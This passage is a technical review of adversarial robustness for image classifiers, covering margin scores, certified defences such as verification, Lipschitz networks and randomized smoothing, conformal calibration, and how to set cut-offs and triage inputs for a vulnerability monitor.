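Liu and colleagues found the same tendency with guaranteed lower bounds instead of logits. These are the averages for their small digit classifier, over ten digits of each kind:

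| Input | Average lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, classified correctly | 0.0227 |
| Altered by FGSM with a step of 0.1 | 0.0091 |
| Altered by FGSM with a step of 0.05 | 0.0066 |
| Altered by CW | 0.0020 |
| Altered by HopSkipJump | 0.0009 |

CW and HopSkipJump search for small changes, so the images they produce lie close to the decision boundary, while a larger FGSM step moves an image farther past it. On CIFAR-10, the bounds for FGSM images were almost indistinguishable from those for correctly classified images. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's low accuracy. A simpler explanation is that ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have very small margins, so a step of 0.05 moves most images well past the boundary.

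### Detection and robust classification

A detector of adversarial examples only has to reject an altered picture, not find its correct label. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time is ignored, this lets a detector handle changes at most twice as large as a robust classifier can.

A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a picture at ε if it accepts the original and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Given such a detector, one can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

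1. If the detector accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for any input that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose an attacker changes a picture by at most ε/2. The original is then within ε/2 of the altered version, so the search has at least one accepted input to find. Any input it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original. The detector labels every accepted input in that range correctly, so the classifier gives the right answer.

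The converse uses a check that rejects every input whose input margin is at most ε/2. Suppose that all points within ε/2 of a picture x have the correct label, and that an altered version x′, within ε of x, passes the check with a wrong label. Then all points within ε/2 of x′ have that wrong label. The point halfway between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both, so it would need two different labels, which is impossible. Tramèr states the theorem for any measure of distance, but this step requires a halfway point. One always exists for l2 and l-infinity changes to pixels, but may not exist if distance is a count of edited words.

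An exact margin check at 8/255 on XU80 would protect 63.89% of the test images against changes of up to 16/255. But it would also reject all 2,980 vulnerable images that the model gets right, so accuracy on unaltered images would drop from 93.69% to 63.89%.

Tramèr used the first construction to examine 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of at least 75% at an l2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best result was 30%. He attributes most of these results to weak tests, in which the attacker ignored the detector.

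This doesn't strictly prove the results wrong, because the implied classifier has to solve an intractable search for every rejected input. Tramèr argues that this caveat does little to defend the results, since nobody knows how to turn extra computation into that kind of robustness and the shortage of training data seems to be the tighter limit. The proof also assumes changes of limited size. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) point out in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that it doesn't apply to their setting, where attackers may submit any input and both sides have limited computing power.

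The same arithmetic can be used to check whether results reported for a margin head are plausible. For example, a report of 85% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255 on a CIFAR-10 model would imply a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best model on RobustBench reaches 73.71%, so it would be more likely that the head was tested with a weak attack.

No such claim exists for the pseudo-margin, because nobody seems to have tested it against an attacker who knows about it. There is little reason to expect it to hold up without changes, since the head is an ordinary neural network trained only on unaltered images, and its loss does nothing to stop a small change to the image from greatly changing its output. A fair test would measure how often an attacker with full knowledge of both networks can change the decision and still get a pseudo-margin above the threshold.

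## From an estimate to a guarantee

A pseudo-margin head can rank images well without guaranteeing anything about any one of them. Suppose it outputs 0.05 for one image and 0.02 for another. As a *ranking*, these outputs mean only that the first image probably has the larger input margin. As an *estimate*, 0.05 means that the first image's input margin is near 0.05 but may be smaller or larger. A *certificate* of 0.05 would mean that no change to the image of size 0.05 or less alters the decision, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

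A certificate gives a lower bound on the input margin, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If an image has a certificate of 0.02 and an attack flips it with a change of 0.05, its input margin is between 0.02 and 0.05.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model can be robust without being certifiable. Heavy augmentation in training may make a network hard to fool without providing a way to prove that it is. For a linear classifier the proof is trivial, but the distances to the decision boundary may be tiny. A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

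### Formal verification

A verifier tries to prove that no change within ε alters a decision. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it also always reaches an answer. A complete verifier can be used to find the input margin by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Eight calls would locate an l-infinity margin between 0 and 1 to within 1/256, about one brightness step.

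Incomplete verifiers save time by approximating. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe *bound propagation*, which encloses the output of each ReLU unit between two straight lines whenever its input could be positive or negative. If the input lies between −1 and 3, the upper line rises from 0 to 3 over that range. At an input of 0, the line allows an output of 0.75, although the unit outputs 0. This slack builds up from layer to layer, so the verifier may fail to prove something true, but it never proves anything false.

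In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition allowed six hours for each set of problems, or 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100. If each of the eight calls ran to that limit, one image could take 29 minutes, and any of the calls could run out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting a problem into cases, which tightens the bounds but requires more computation.

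Even a proof doesn't quite guarantee how a network behaves when it runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their results. The organisers needed special rules for alleged counterexamples so close to a boundary that rounding determines their class.

### Lipschitz networks and the CLEVER score

If verifying each image takes too much computation, one alternative is to build a network whose sensitivity is known in advance. For any network with Lipschitz constant L, the logit margin divided by √2·L is a certified l2 radius. For l-infinity, the theorem from Brau and colleagues has 2 in place of √2.

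Most ordinary networks have a finite L, but its exact value is unknown. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, which is usually far above the true value. If each of 20 layers could double the size of a change, the bound on L would be about a million, and a logit margin of 10 would certify an l2 radius of only 0.000007.

A *Lipschitz network* avoids this by keeping every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 or below, so a logit margin of 1 certifies a radius of 0.71. Computing the certificate takes a single forward pass. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built such networks to label every pixel of a street scene. They computed certificates for 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images in under 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing.

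The method requires designing and training a special network, so it can't certify a classifier that already exists. These networks have also been hard to scale, though that is changing. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. At an l2 distance of 1, the networks' certified accuracy (the share of images both correctly classified and certified) was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

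Because L is the same for every image, a Lipschitz certificate ranks images exactly as the logit margin does. It guarantees a distance but adds no information about which images are more vulnerable. A network would be perfectly margin-consistent if its logit margin fell at the same rate on the way to the boundary from every image. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks designed to do this, called *signed distance classifiers*, whose certificate equals the input margin.

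*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the CLEVER score, which works on existing classifiers. CLEVER samples slopes at points around the image and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope nearby. The score is the logit gap divided by that slope. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a paper about a software library, explains that the steepest slope generally has no formula or known upper bound, so CLEVER has to estimate it. The score is therefore an estimated lower bound, and it may be too high if the samples miss a steep region.

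*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) compares the scores with the sizes of the changes that the CW attack found. The scores were always smaller, as lower bounds should be. This is a weak check, because the attack also overestimates the margin. If the true margin is 0.05 and the attack finds 0.10, a score of 0.08 passes the check even though it is too high to be a lower bound.

### Randomized smoothing

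Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with a *smoothed classifier*, whose answer is the original's most common label over many noisy copies of the picture. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy votes for the winning class. If p is above 1/2, no change with an l2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a normal distribution lies below. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.90 and 1.64 for 0.95. The theorem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) also uses the runner-up's share, which can make the radius slightly larger.

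The formula comes from a worst case. Suppose an attacker moves the picture by a distance r. Among all classifiers that give the winner a share p at the original picture, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. To leave a share p on the winner's side, that boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away. After the move, the winner's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

which stays above one half until r reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes, so the radius is safe for all of them. It is also the largest that anyone can guarantee from p alone.

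The radius applies to the smoothed classifier. For example, a classifier for one-pixel images might answer "cat" everywhere except between 0.501 and 0.502, where it answers "dog". For an image with pixel value 0.5, its input margin is 0.001. With σ = 0.5, only about 0.08% of noisy copies land in the "dog" range, so the smoothed classifier's radius is about 1.58, more than the full span of pixel values. Both numbers are correct, but quoting the smoothed radius for the original classifier would greatly overstate its robustness.

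Nobody can compute p exactly, so one counts votes and uses a lower confidence bound. The bound limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If the network classifies all 10,000 copies as "cat", the 99.9% lower bound on p is 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.60 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 1.91. Park and colleagues estimate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

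### Predicting the radius in one pass

RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, replaces this voting with a prediction q of the winning share, from a head trained on past votes. If q is too high, the radius is too large and the certificate is false. Park and colleagues therefore subtract an offset δ, which they choose by *conformal calibration*:

1. Take pictures that played no part in training, such as 1,000 from the CIFAR-10 test set.
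2. For each one, count votes on noisy copies and compute a lower confidence bound on the share that goes to the head's predicted class.
3. Subtract this bound from q to get the head's error on that picture.
4. Sort the errors. To allow a failure rate of 24.9%, set δ to the 752nd smallest of the 1,000, or to zero if that error is negative.

If a new picture comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any place in the order, so it exceeds δ at most 24.9% of the time. The guarantee then follows from a chain of inequalities:

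q − δ ≤ lower bound from votes ≤ true share of the predicted class ≤ p

The new picture does not require an actual vote, because the proof uses only a hypothetical one. The whole chain of reasoning holds with a probability of at least 75%, after allowing 0.1% for the chance that a confidence bound is too high. If q − δ is above one half, the smoothed classifier must also choose the predicted class, since no other class can have more than half of the votes.

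If σ = 0.5, q = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the radius would be 0.5 × 1.64 = 0.82 before the correction. The correction lowers the share to 0.90 and the radius to 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The same offset removes a larger fraction of the radius when the prediction is less confident. A predicted share of 0.55 would give a radius of 0.06 before the correction and zero after it.

A failure rate of 25% is very high for a certificate, but Park and colleagues use it in their main comparison. They also report the offsets for stricter rates. Since q can't exceed 1, each offset limits the radius to σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ), even for a picture about which the head is certain:

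| Allowed failure rate | CIFAR-10: offset | CIFAR-10: largest radius | CIFAR-100: offset | CIFAR-100: largest radius | Tiny ImageNet: offset | Tiny ImageNet: largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.57 | none | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.76 | none | 0.66 | none |

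At a failure rate of 5%, RRISE can't certify any CIFAR-100 pictures. Voting is much less sensitive to the failure rate. If 95% of the votes from 10,000 copies go to the winning class, lowering the failure rate from 25% to 0.1% shrinks the radius by only about 3%. Comparing the two methods at 25% therefore favors RRISE.

In that comparison, RRISE's certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of voting with 10,000 copies on all four datasets. On CIFAR-100, RRISE reaches 33.91% and voting reaches 34.75%. On Tiny ImageNet, they reach 27.43% and 27.98%. But RRISE's figures don't change with the offset, so the true certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 is probably lower.

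Park and colleagues also report that RRISE has 1.91 times the certified accuracy of an earlier single-pass method on CIFAR-100 and 1.23 times on Tiny ImageNet. The gap seems to come more from the earlier method's random initial weights than from its loss function, which they blame. When they started that method from the classifier's weights, its certified accuracy rose from 17.76% to 40.04% on CIFAR-100 and from 22.37% to 29.06% on Tiny ImageNet, above RRISE on both. RRISE still needs smaller offsets, 0.16 against 0.42 on CIFAR-100, so correction should reduce its radii less.

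RRISE reduces total computation for anyone who certifies enough pictures. Counting 10,000 votes for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures takes 500 million passes. Each new picture then saves almost 10,000 passes, so RRISE makes up for the initial computation after about 50,000 pictures on both CIFAR datasets and about 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet. Compared with methods that stop voting early, Park and colleagues put this point at 180,000 to 210,000 pictures on CIFAR-10. Those figures correspond to loose stopping rules that need fewer than 2,800 passes per picture. The same arithmetic gives roughly 70,000 to 85,000 pictures for the stricter rules in their main comparison.

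RRISE involves three classifiers: the original one, the smoothed one and the network that predicts the votes. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which keeps its answer on every altered picture within the radius. A user who runs only the predictor to save time gets the predictor's answer instead, and the predictor is an ordinary network that an attacker may be able to fool. To benefit from the guarantee under attack, the user would have to go back to counting votes.

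### A no-flip certificate for mild changes

Kalita and Singh also use conformal calibration, but their certificate applies to the original classifier. It covers the six mild changes in their consistency check, such as a two-degree rotation or light noise. It relies on their inequality, which shows that the predicted class can change only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the distance the logits move.

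For each of 1,000 calibration images, the method applies all six changes and records √2 times the largest displacement. At an allowed failure rate β of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. The method certifies a new image if its logit margin is above the threshold. A certified image's prediction can flip only if the image's own value is also above the threshold, and a new image's value is above it with probability at most 5%. Calibration needs no correct labels, and certifying an image takes one forward pass.

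The 5% limits how often an image is certified *and* flips, counted over all images. It is not a limit on how often certified images flip. Averaged over 84 runs, the method certified 23.2% of images at β = 0.05. The guarantee would still hold if 5 in every 100 images were certified and flipped, which is 5 out of 23.2, or about 22% of the certified ones. The same division gives the last column but one here:

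| β | Images certified | Certified and flipped, observed | Flip rate among certified, guaranteed | Flip rate among certified, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.6% | 0.00% | at most 8% | about 0 |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | 0.02% | at most 22% | about 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 29.5% | 0.05% | at most 34% | about 0.2% |

A smaller β therefore gives certified images a much stronger guarantee, but certifies fewer images. At β = 0.05, only 1.2% of images were certified for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and the guarantee would hold even if all of them flipped. For vision transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, 63.5% were certified, which limits the flip rate among them to about 8%.

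The observed rates are far lower because the rule is conservative. A large displacement flips the decision only if it raises a rival class and lowers the leading one by enough, and most don't point in that direction. In the worst of the 84 runs, 0.3% of images were both certified and flipped at β = 0.05. The network classified 98.9% of certified images correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest. That makes the rule a useful filter, but the guarantee doesn't cover correctness.

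The certificate doesn't cover attacks either. The proof would allow PGD as a seventh change, since it works for any fixed procedure that alters images. But the certificate would then cover PGD only with the settings used, and an attacker could choose others. The threshold would probably also rise a good deal, because attacks are designed to move the logits much further than a slight blur does.

### Why attack-based labels give no certificate of robustness

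Calibrating a pseudo-margin in the same way would not give a certified distance. Let g be the head's output for an image, d the true input margin and a the margin that an attack measured. One could choose δ so that g − δ ≤ a on 95% of calibration images, but a is only an upper bound on d, so g − δ could still exceed d on those images.

This fails because attack-based labels are upper bounds. Calibration gives g − δ ≤ a and the attack gives d ≤ a, so g − δ can still exceed d. Suppose g is 9/255, δ is 1/255 and the attack measures a = 9/255, but the true margin d is 7/255. The calibrated value, 8/255, is below a but still too high. More calibration images wouldn't help, since the error is in the labels. In RRISE's chain, by contrast, the measured value is below the true one.

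Such a calibration would guarantee that the same attack, with the same settings, finds no adversarial perturbation smaller than g − δ on 95% of new images. That may be useful, but it becomes out of date once someone writes a better attack.

The labels do support a guarantee in the opposite direction. If one chooses δ so that a ≤ g + δ on 95% of calibration images, then for a new image

d ≤ a ≤ g + δ

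with a probability of at least 95%. Attack-based labels can therefore certify that images are *vulnerable*, without attacking them. As with the no-flip certificate, the 5% counts failures over all images, so the failure rate among those flagged as vulnerable could be higher.

To certify robustness, one would need a verifier's lower bound ℓ on the true margin d of each calibration image. If δ is chosen so that g − δ ≤ ℓ, then g − δ ≤ d, because ℓ ≤ d. The head could still learn from attack-based labels, because only the thousand or so calibration images need verified bounds. Nobody seems to have tried this with a pseudo-margin. The obstacle is that verified bounds on large networks are often loose. If ℓ were a fifth of the true margin on many images, δ would have to be large enough to cover the difference, and few images would keep a positive certificate.

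### Exchangeability and attackers

Every conformal guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new image are *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint probability. Images drawn independently from the same source satisfy this. Exchangeability makes the new image no more likely to have the largest error than any calibration image, and the proofs rely only on this property.

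A change in the data breaks the assumption. Park and colleagues acknowledge that RRISE may need recalibrating when its inputs change, and Kalita and Singh note that the class proportions of their retinal scans differ between calibration and test. The rule can still fail safely. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a threshold set on clean images certified at most 0.8%, and none of those flipped. But the theory doesn't guarantee this for other changes in the data.

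Suppose a calibrated estimate is too high for 5% of images. That rate is an average over images that nobody chose with the estimate in mind, an assumption that an attacker deliberately breaks. Someone who submits ordinary photographs will hit one of the 5% about once in 20 attempts, but an attacker can search for those images and submit nothing else. An attacker can also alter a picture until the estimate is too high, which produces an input unlike anything in the calibration set.

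Verification and Lipschitz certificates don't have this weakness, because they hold for every input, however someone chose it. Randomized smoothing with fresh votes doesn't have it either, because its small failure probability comes from noise that the user draws after the attacker has committed to a picture. RRISE loses that protection by replacing the votes with a prediction, because its failures then depend on the picture the attacker chooses.

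## Choosing a threshold and using the score

Turning a margin score into a yes-or-no warning requires a cut-off below which an input is flagged. Choosing the cut-off requires a sample of attacked images, preferably ones that were not used to train either the classifier or the head.

If 175 of 500 attacked images have an input margin of at most 8/255, the cut-off for catching 95% of vulnerable inputs is the 168th smallest score among those 175. The rank again comes from the conformal rule, since 95% of 176, rounded up, is 168. A new vulnerable image from the same source then scores at or below the cut-off with probability at least 95%. This probability is an average over possible samples, and the detection rate of any one cut-off set from 175 vulnerable images will usually lie between about 92% and 98%.

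The rule needs at least 19 vulnerable images, and with exactly 19 the cut-off is the highest score among them. If 5% of inputs are vulnerable, finding that many means attacking about 400. A weak attack misses some vulnerable images, and these probably have higher scores than the ones it finds, so the cut-off comes out too low.

Cut-offs don't carry over between models, even models with the same architecture. Ngnawé and colleagues found their lowest and highest CIFAR-10 cut-offs, 1.20 on AD10 and 11.04 on MD0, on two ResNet-18s. A monitor that used AD10's cut-off on MD0 would miss every vulnerable image with a logit margin between 1.20 and 11.04. Training affects the scale of the logits as well as the position of the boundary, so retraining a model also requires a new cut-off.

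A pseudo-margin head estimates a distance in pixel values, so its output can be compared directly with the attack budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Because the head makes errors in both directions, a cut-off of 0.031 will miss many images whose margins are just below it. Catching 95% of vulnerable images probably takes a higher cut-off, which again has to be chosen using attacked images.

The 95% figure is also a choice. If missing a vulnerable input is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging every input whose probability of being vulnerable is above 1/20 minimizes the expected harm. One can estimate that probability by grouping the attacked images by score and computing the fraction of each group that is vulnerable.

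### What the flags contain

Suppose XU80 receives 10,000 inputs and 35% of them are vulnerable at 8/255, which fits its published accuracies. At 95% detection, the false positive rate is 33.00% for the head and 83.42% for the logit margin:

| 35% vulnerable | Head: flagged | Head: passed | Logit margin: flagged | Logit margin: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 3,325 | 175 | 3,325 | 175 |
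| Not vulnerable | 2,145 | 4,355 | 5,422 | 1,078 |
| Share vulnerable | 61% | 3.9% | 38% | 14% |

Of the inputs the head flags, 61% are vulnerable, compared with 38% for the logit margin and 35% for flags placed at random. Both scores miss 175 vulnerable inputs, but the head passes 4,530 inputs in total and the logit margin only 1,253, so a smaller share of the inputs the head passes are vulnerable.

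Now suppose that only 5% of the inputs are vulnerable and the error rates stay the same:

| 5% vulnerable | Head: flagged | Head: passed | Logit margin: flagged | Logit margin: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 475 | 25 | 475 | 25 |
| Not vulnerable | 3,135 | 6,365 | 7,925 | 1,575 |
| Share vulnerable | 13% | 0.4% | 5.7% | 1.6% |

The head separates the two groups as well as before, but almost seven in eight of its flags are now false alarms. An operator who sees only the flags might well start to ignore them.

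The second table assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed. A smaller ε also makes vulnerable inputs rarer, but it does so by moving images from one group to the other, so one has to measure the false positive rate again. Ngnawé and colleagues note that the two groups become very unequal in size when ε is below 2/255 or above 16/255.

### Estimating robust accuracy from 500 attacks

The logit margin can also help to estimate the robust accuracy of a whole model without attacking the whole test set. Ngnawé and colleagues propose this procedure:

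1. Draw 500 of the 10,000 test images at random and measure their input margins with an attack.
2. Label each one vulnerable or not at the chosen ε.
3. Try logit margin cut-offs that catch at least 80% of the vulnerable images. Keep the one for which the share of sampled images that are correctly classified and above the cut-off comes closest to the sample's robust accuracy.
4. Apply that cut-off to all 10,000 images. The share that are correctly classified and above it is the estimate.

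If the labels are missing, the share of inputs below the cut-off still estimates how many are vulnerable.

The estimates were compared with the robust accuracies on RobustBench, and the absolute error was averaged over ten random samples of each size. A sample of 100 images was enough for some models. With 300 or more images, the average error was below 2 percentage points in most cases, and with 500 it was small for all the strongly margin-consistent models. The estimates were poor on DI0 and XU80.

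These errors should be compared with the error from attacking the same images and reporting their robust accuracy directly. For a model with a robust accuracy near 60%, simple sampling theory shows that this direct method has an average error of about 2.2 points with 300 images and 1.7 with 500. An error "below 2" at 300 images is therefore not much of an improvement, and Ngnawé and colleagues don't make the comparison.

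Researchers already use plain sampling. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) attacked a fixed random subset of 512 images and got robust accuracies within 1.5 points of RobustBench's for most models, though one ImageNet model was off by 1.8. Scionis and colleagues measured 64.8% under AutoAttack on 1,000 images for what appears to be XU80, against 63.89% on the full test set. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attacks a quarter of the CIFAR test images and cuts the attack from 100 steps to 40. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points above RobustBench's, partly because some borderline images survive the shorter attack, an error that a larger sample wouldn't remove.

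A guaranteed error bound is much wider than the typical error. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) measures robustness on 5,000 images and uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average over a random sample, to show that the result is within about 2 points of the true value with 99% probability. For 500 images, the same formula gives about 7 points.

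The logit margin should still help in principle. If it ranked images perfectly, the right cut-off would lie between two neighbouring images in the sorted sample. About one in 500 test images would fall in that gap, so the error would be around 0.2 points. With an imperfect ranking, the error depends on how often the logit margin and the attack give different results. If they differ on 10% of images, the standard error at 500 images is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 for plain sampling.

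Step 3 may be partly responsible for the failure on DI0 and XU80. If a score carried no information about margins, catching 80% of the vulnerable images would require flagging 80% of all images, and the estimate for DI0 could not exceed about 17%, although its robust accuracy is 41.44%. DI0's logit margin is more informative than that, but the restriction would still lower the estimate.

A standard correction from survey sampling avoids this bias. Suppose 60% of all test images are classified correctly and score above the cut-off. In the sample, the figure is 62%, while robust accuracy measured by the attack is 64%. The cut-off underestimates the sample's robust accuracy by 2 points, so the corrected estimate for the full test set is 60% plus 2 points, or 62%. If the cut-off was chosen in advance, this estimate is right on average no matter how bad the score is, though a bad score makes it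 noisier.

### Comparing classes

A robust model is often more robust on some classes than on others. Ngnawé and colleagues checked whether these differences appear in the logit margin by plotting the input margins and logit margins of each CIFAR-10 class for two models. On the strongly margin-consistent model, the differences between classes in input margin also appeared in the logit margins, and Kendall's tau stayed high within every class, so one could find that model's weak classes without running an attack. On the weakly consistent model, tau varied between classes, and the logit margin did not reliably indicate which classes were weak.

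A high tau within each class isn't enough for this purpose. If the logit margin in the cats and ships example falls at a rate of 100 for every cat and 30 for every ship, the ranking within each class is perfect. But a cat with an input margin of 0.025 has a logit margin of 2.5, while a ship with an input margin of 0.05 has one of 1.5. A monitor with a cut-off of 2 passes the vulnerable cat and flags the robust ship, and cats look like the safer class.

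An overall detection rate can hide the same problem. In the XU80 example, the head detects 3,325 of 3,500 vulnerable inputs, or 95%. If 500 of the 3,500 were cats, the head could detect only 375 of them (75%) and still reach 95% overall by detecting 2,950 of the other 3,000.

Separate cut-offs for each class would help, as long as they use the class the model predicts, because the correct class of a new input is unknown. Setting them also requires attacking more images. A sample of 500 images with ten equally common classes contains only about 17 or 18 vulnerable images per class, too few for the 95% rule. Finding 100 vulnerable images per class would require attacking about 2,900 images.

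### Triage and its costs

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the score to decide which inputs deserve a thorough attack or formal verification. The costs differ enormously:

| Method | Cost per image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | One forward pass | A score |
| Trained head | One forward pass plus about 0.03% | A score |
| AutoAttack, apparently on XU80 | 6,411 forward and backward passes on average | A successful alteration, or none found |
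| Randomized smoothing on ImageNet | Up to 100,000 forward passes | A certificate for the smoothed classifier |
| Verification of small CIFAR-100 networks | Up to 100 seconds | A proof, a counterexample or no answer |

The average for AutoAttack comes from Scionis and colleagues, but the number of passes differs greatly between images because the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. Across their l-infinity results, the average number of passes rises almost linearly with robust accuracy. The line implies about 200 passes for an image that AutoAttack flips and about 9,800 for one that it doesn't.

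False alarms therefore account for nearly all the compute used in triage. Attacking all 10,000 inputs in the first XU80 example would take about 64 million passes. Attacking only the inputs that the head flags would take about 22 million, two-thirds fewer, but would leave the 175 vulnerable inputs that it misses unexamined. Using the logit margin instead would take about 54 million passes, only a sixth fewer than attacking every input.

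Starting with an attack that uses few queries can save more computation. The ensembles of Scionis and colleagues come in three sizes, and a user can extend a run from 4,000 queries to 8,000 or 12,000. On the same model, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 64.7% after both 4,000 and 12,000 queries. If an attack succeeds at any budget, the input is vulnerable and needs no further testing, but a failed attack never proves that an input is safe.

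Only a verifier can prove that an input is robust. If the aim is to collect certificates, high-scoring inputs are the better candidates, because most of those with the lowest scores cannot be certified. Low-scoring inputs should go to an attack first, and then to a verifier if the attack fails.

The verifier may not be an option for a model like XU80. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the best tool settled 160 of 200 problems (127 proofs and 33 counterexamples) on CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The benchmark's organisers had removed the easy cases, but XU80's architecture is roughly ten times as large as those networks. Special training makes verification easier, and on six networks trained this way, only 2,994 of 60,000 problems ran past a limit of 1,000 seconds. But those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing, and the two networks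 trained for 8/255 classify only 57% to 58% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

There is some reason to send low-scoring inputs to a person, who can check whether the label is right, because *RAT* finds that a small input margin predicts errors better than other confidence measures on many benchmarks. But XU80 makes only 631 errors on the test set, so it classifies at least 88% of the 5,470 inputs the head flags correctly. Human review would be practical only for the very lowest scores, or for inputs that also have low confidence.

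### Checks before relying on a score

Most of these checks can use a few hundred attacked images that played no part in setting the cut-off:

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Attack the sample again with a different attack and with more steps | Measured margins shrink, or robust accuracy drops by more than about a point |
| Compute tau between score and input margin | Tau is far below 0.68, the lowest value among the 30 models where the logit margin works |
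| Apply the cut-off to the fresh sample | With about 175 vulnerable images in each sample, detection is below about 90% |
| Compare the head with the logit margin and the maximum class probability | The head ranks images no better than they do |
| Compute detection separately for each predicted class | One class is far below the rest |
| Compare the share of flags on live inputs with the share in testing | The share changes markedly |
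| Run the altered inputs through the complete system | The system rejects them or keeps its original decision |
| Let an attacker target the model and the score together | The decision changes while the score stays above the cut-off |

The first check comes before the others because every other measurement except the share of flags relies on the attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images, repeats an older checklist for sound evaluation, which calls for attacks adapted to the defence, several different attacks, and evidence that each has converged. In the paper that introduced AutoAttack, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the targeted version of FAB gave robust accuracy 0.35 to 0.78 points higher than the full ensemble did on eight CIFAR-10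 models. The defences' own papers had reported figures up to 4.6 points too high on the same models. A gap of half a point is therefore normal, but a gap of several points means the margin labels need redoing.

If the share of flagged inputs changes, the live inputs may be more vulnerable, or the score may have stopped working on them. The only way to tell which is to attack a new sample of these inputs.

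*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), for example, checks the complete system around a classifier that helps align devices that control stray particles in an accelerator. The study reconstructs each altered input as a raw signal and counts the attack as successful only if the signal is physically admissible and changes the decision of the whole deployed pipeline. Testing attacks on the network alone could make the system look more fragile than it is, and a cut-off set from those results would flag too many inputs.

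### Whether anyone uses these scores

There seems to be no documented deployment of a logit margin or pseudo-margin monitor. Ngnawé and colleagues cite real-time use in high-stakes systems as motivation, but they test their method only on standard image datasets. The collimator study examines a classifier in actual use, but it measures robustness by attacking recorded data, not by scoring each new input.

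*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) proposes a monitor that needs no margin estimate. The monitor stores a system's past inputs and outputs, and raises an alarm when a new input closely resembles an old one but gets a very different output. It needs no access to the model's features and no attacked sample, so it avoids setting a cut-off on a margin score. However, it can raise an alarm only after both inputs have arrived, whereas a margin score can flag a fragile decision before anyone has tried to exploit it.
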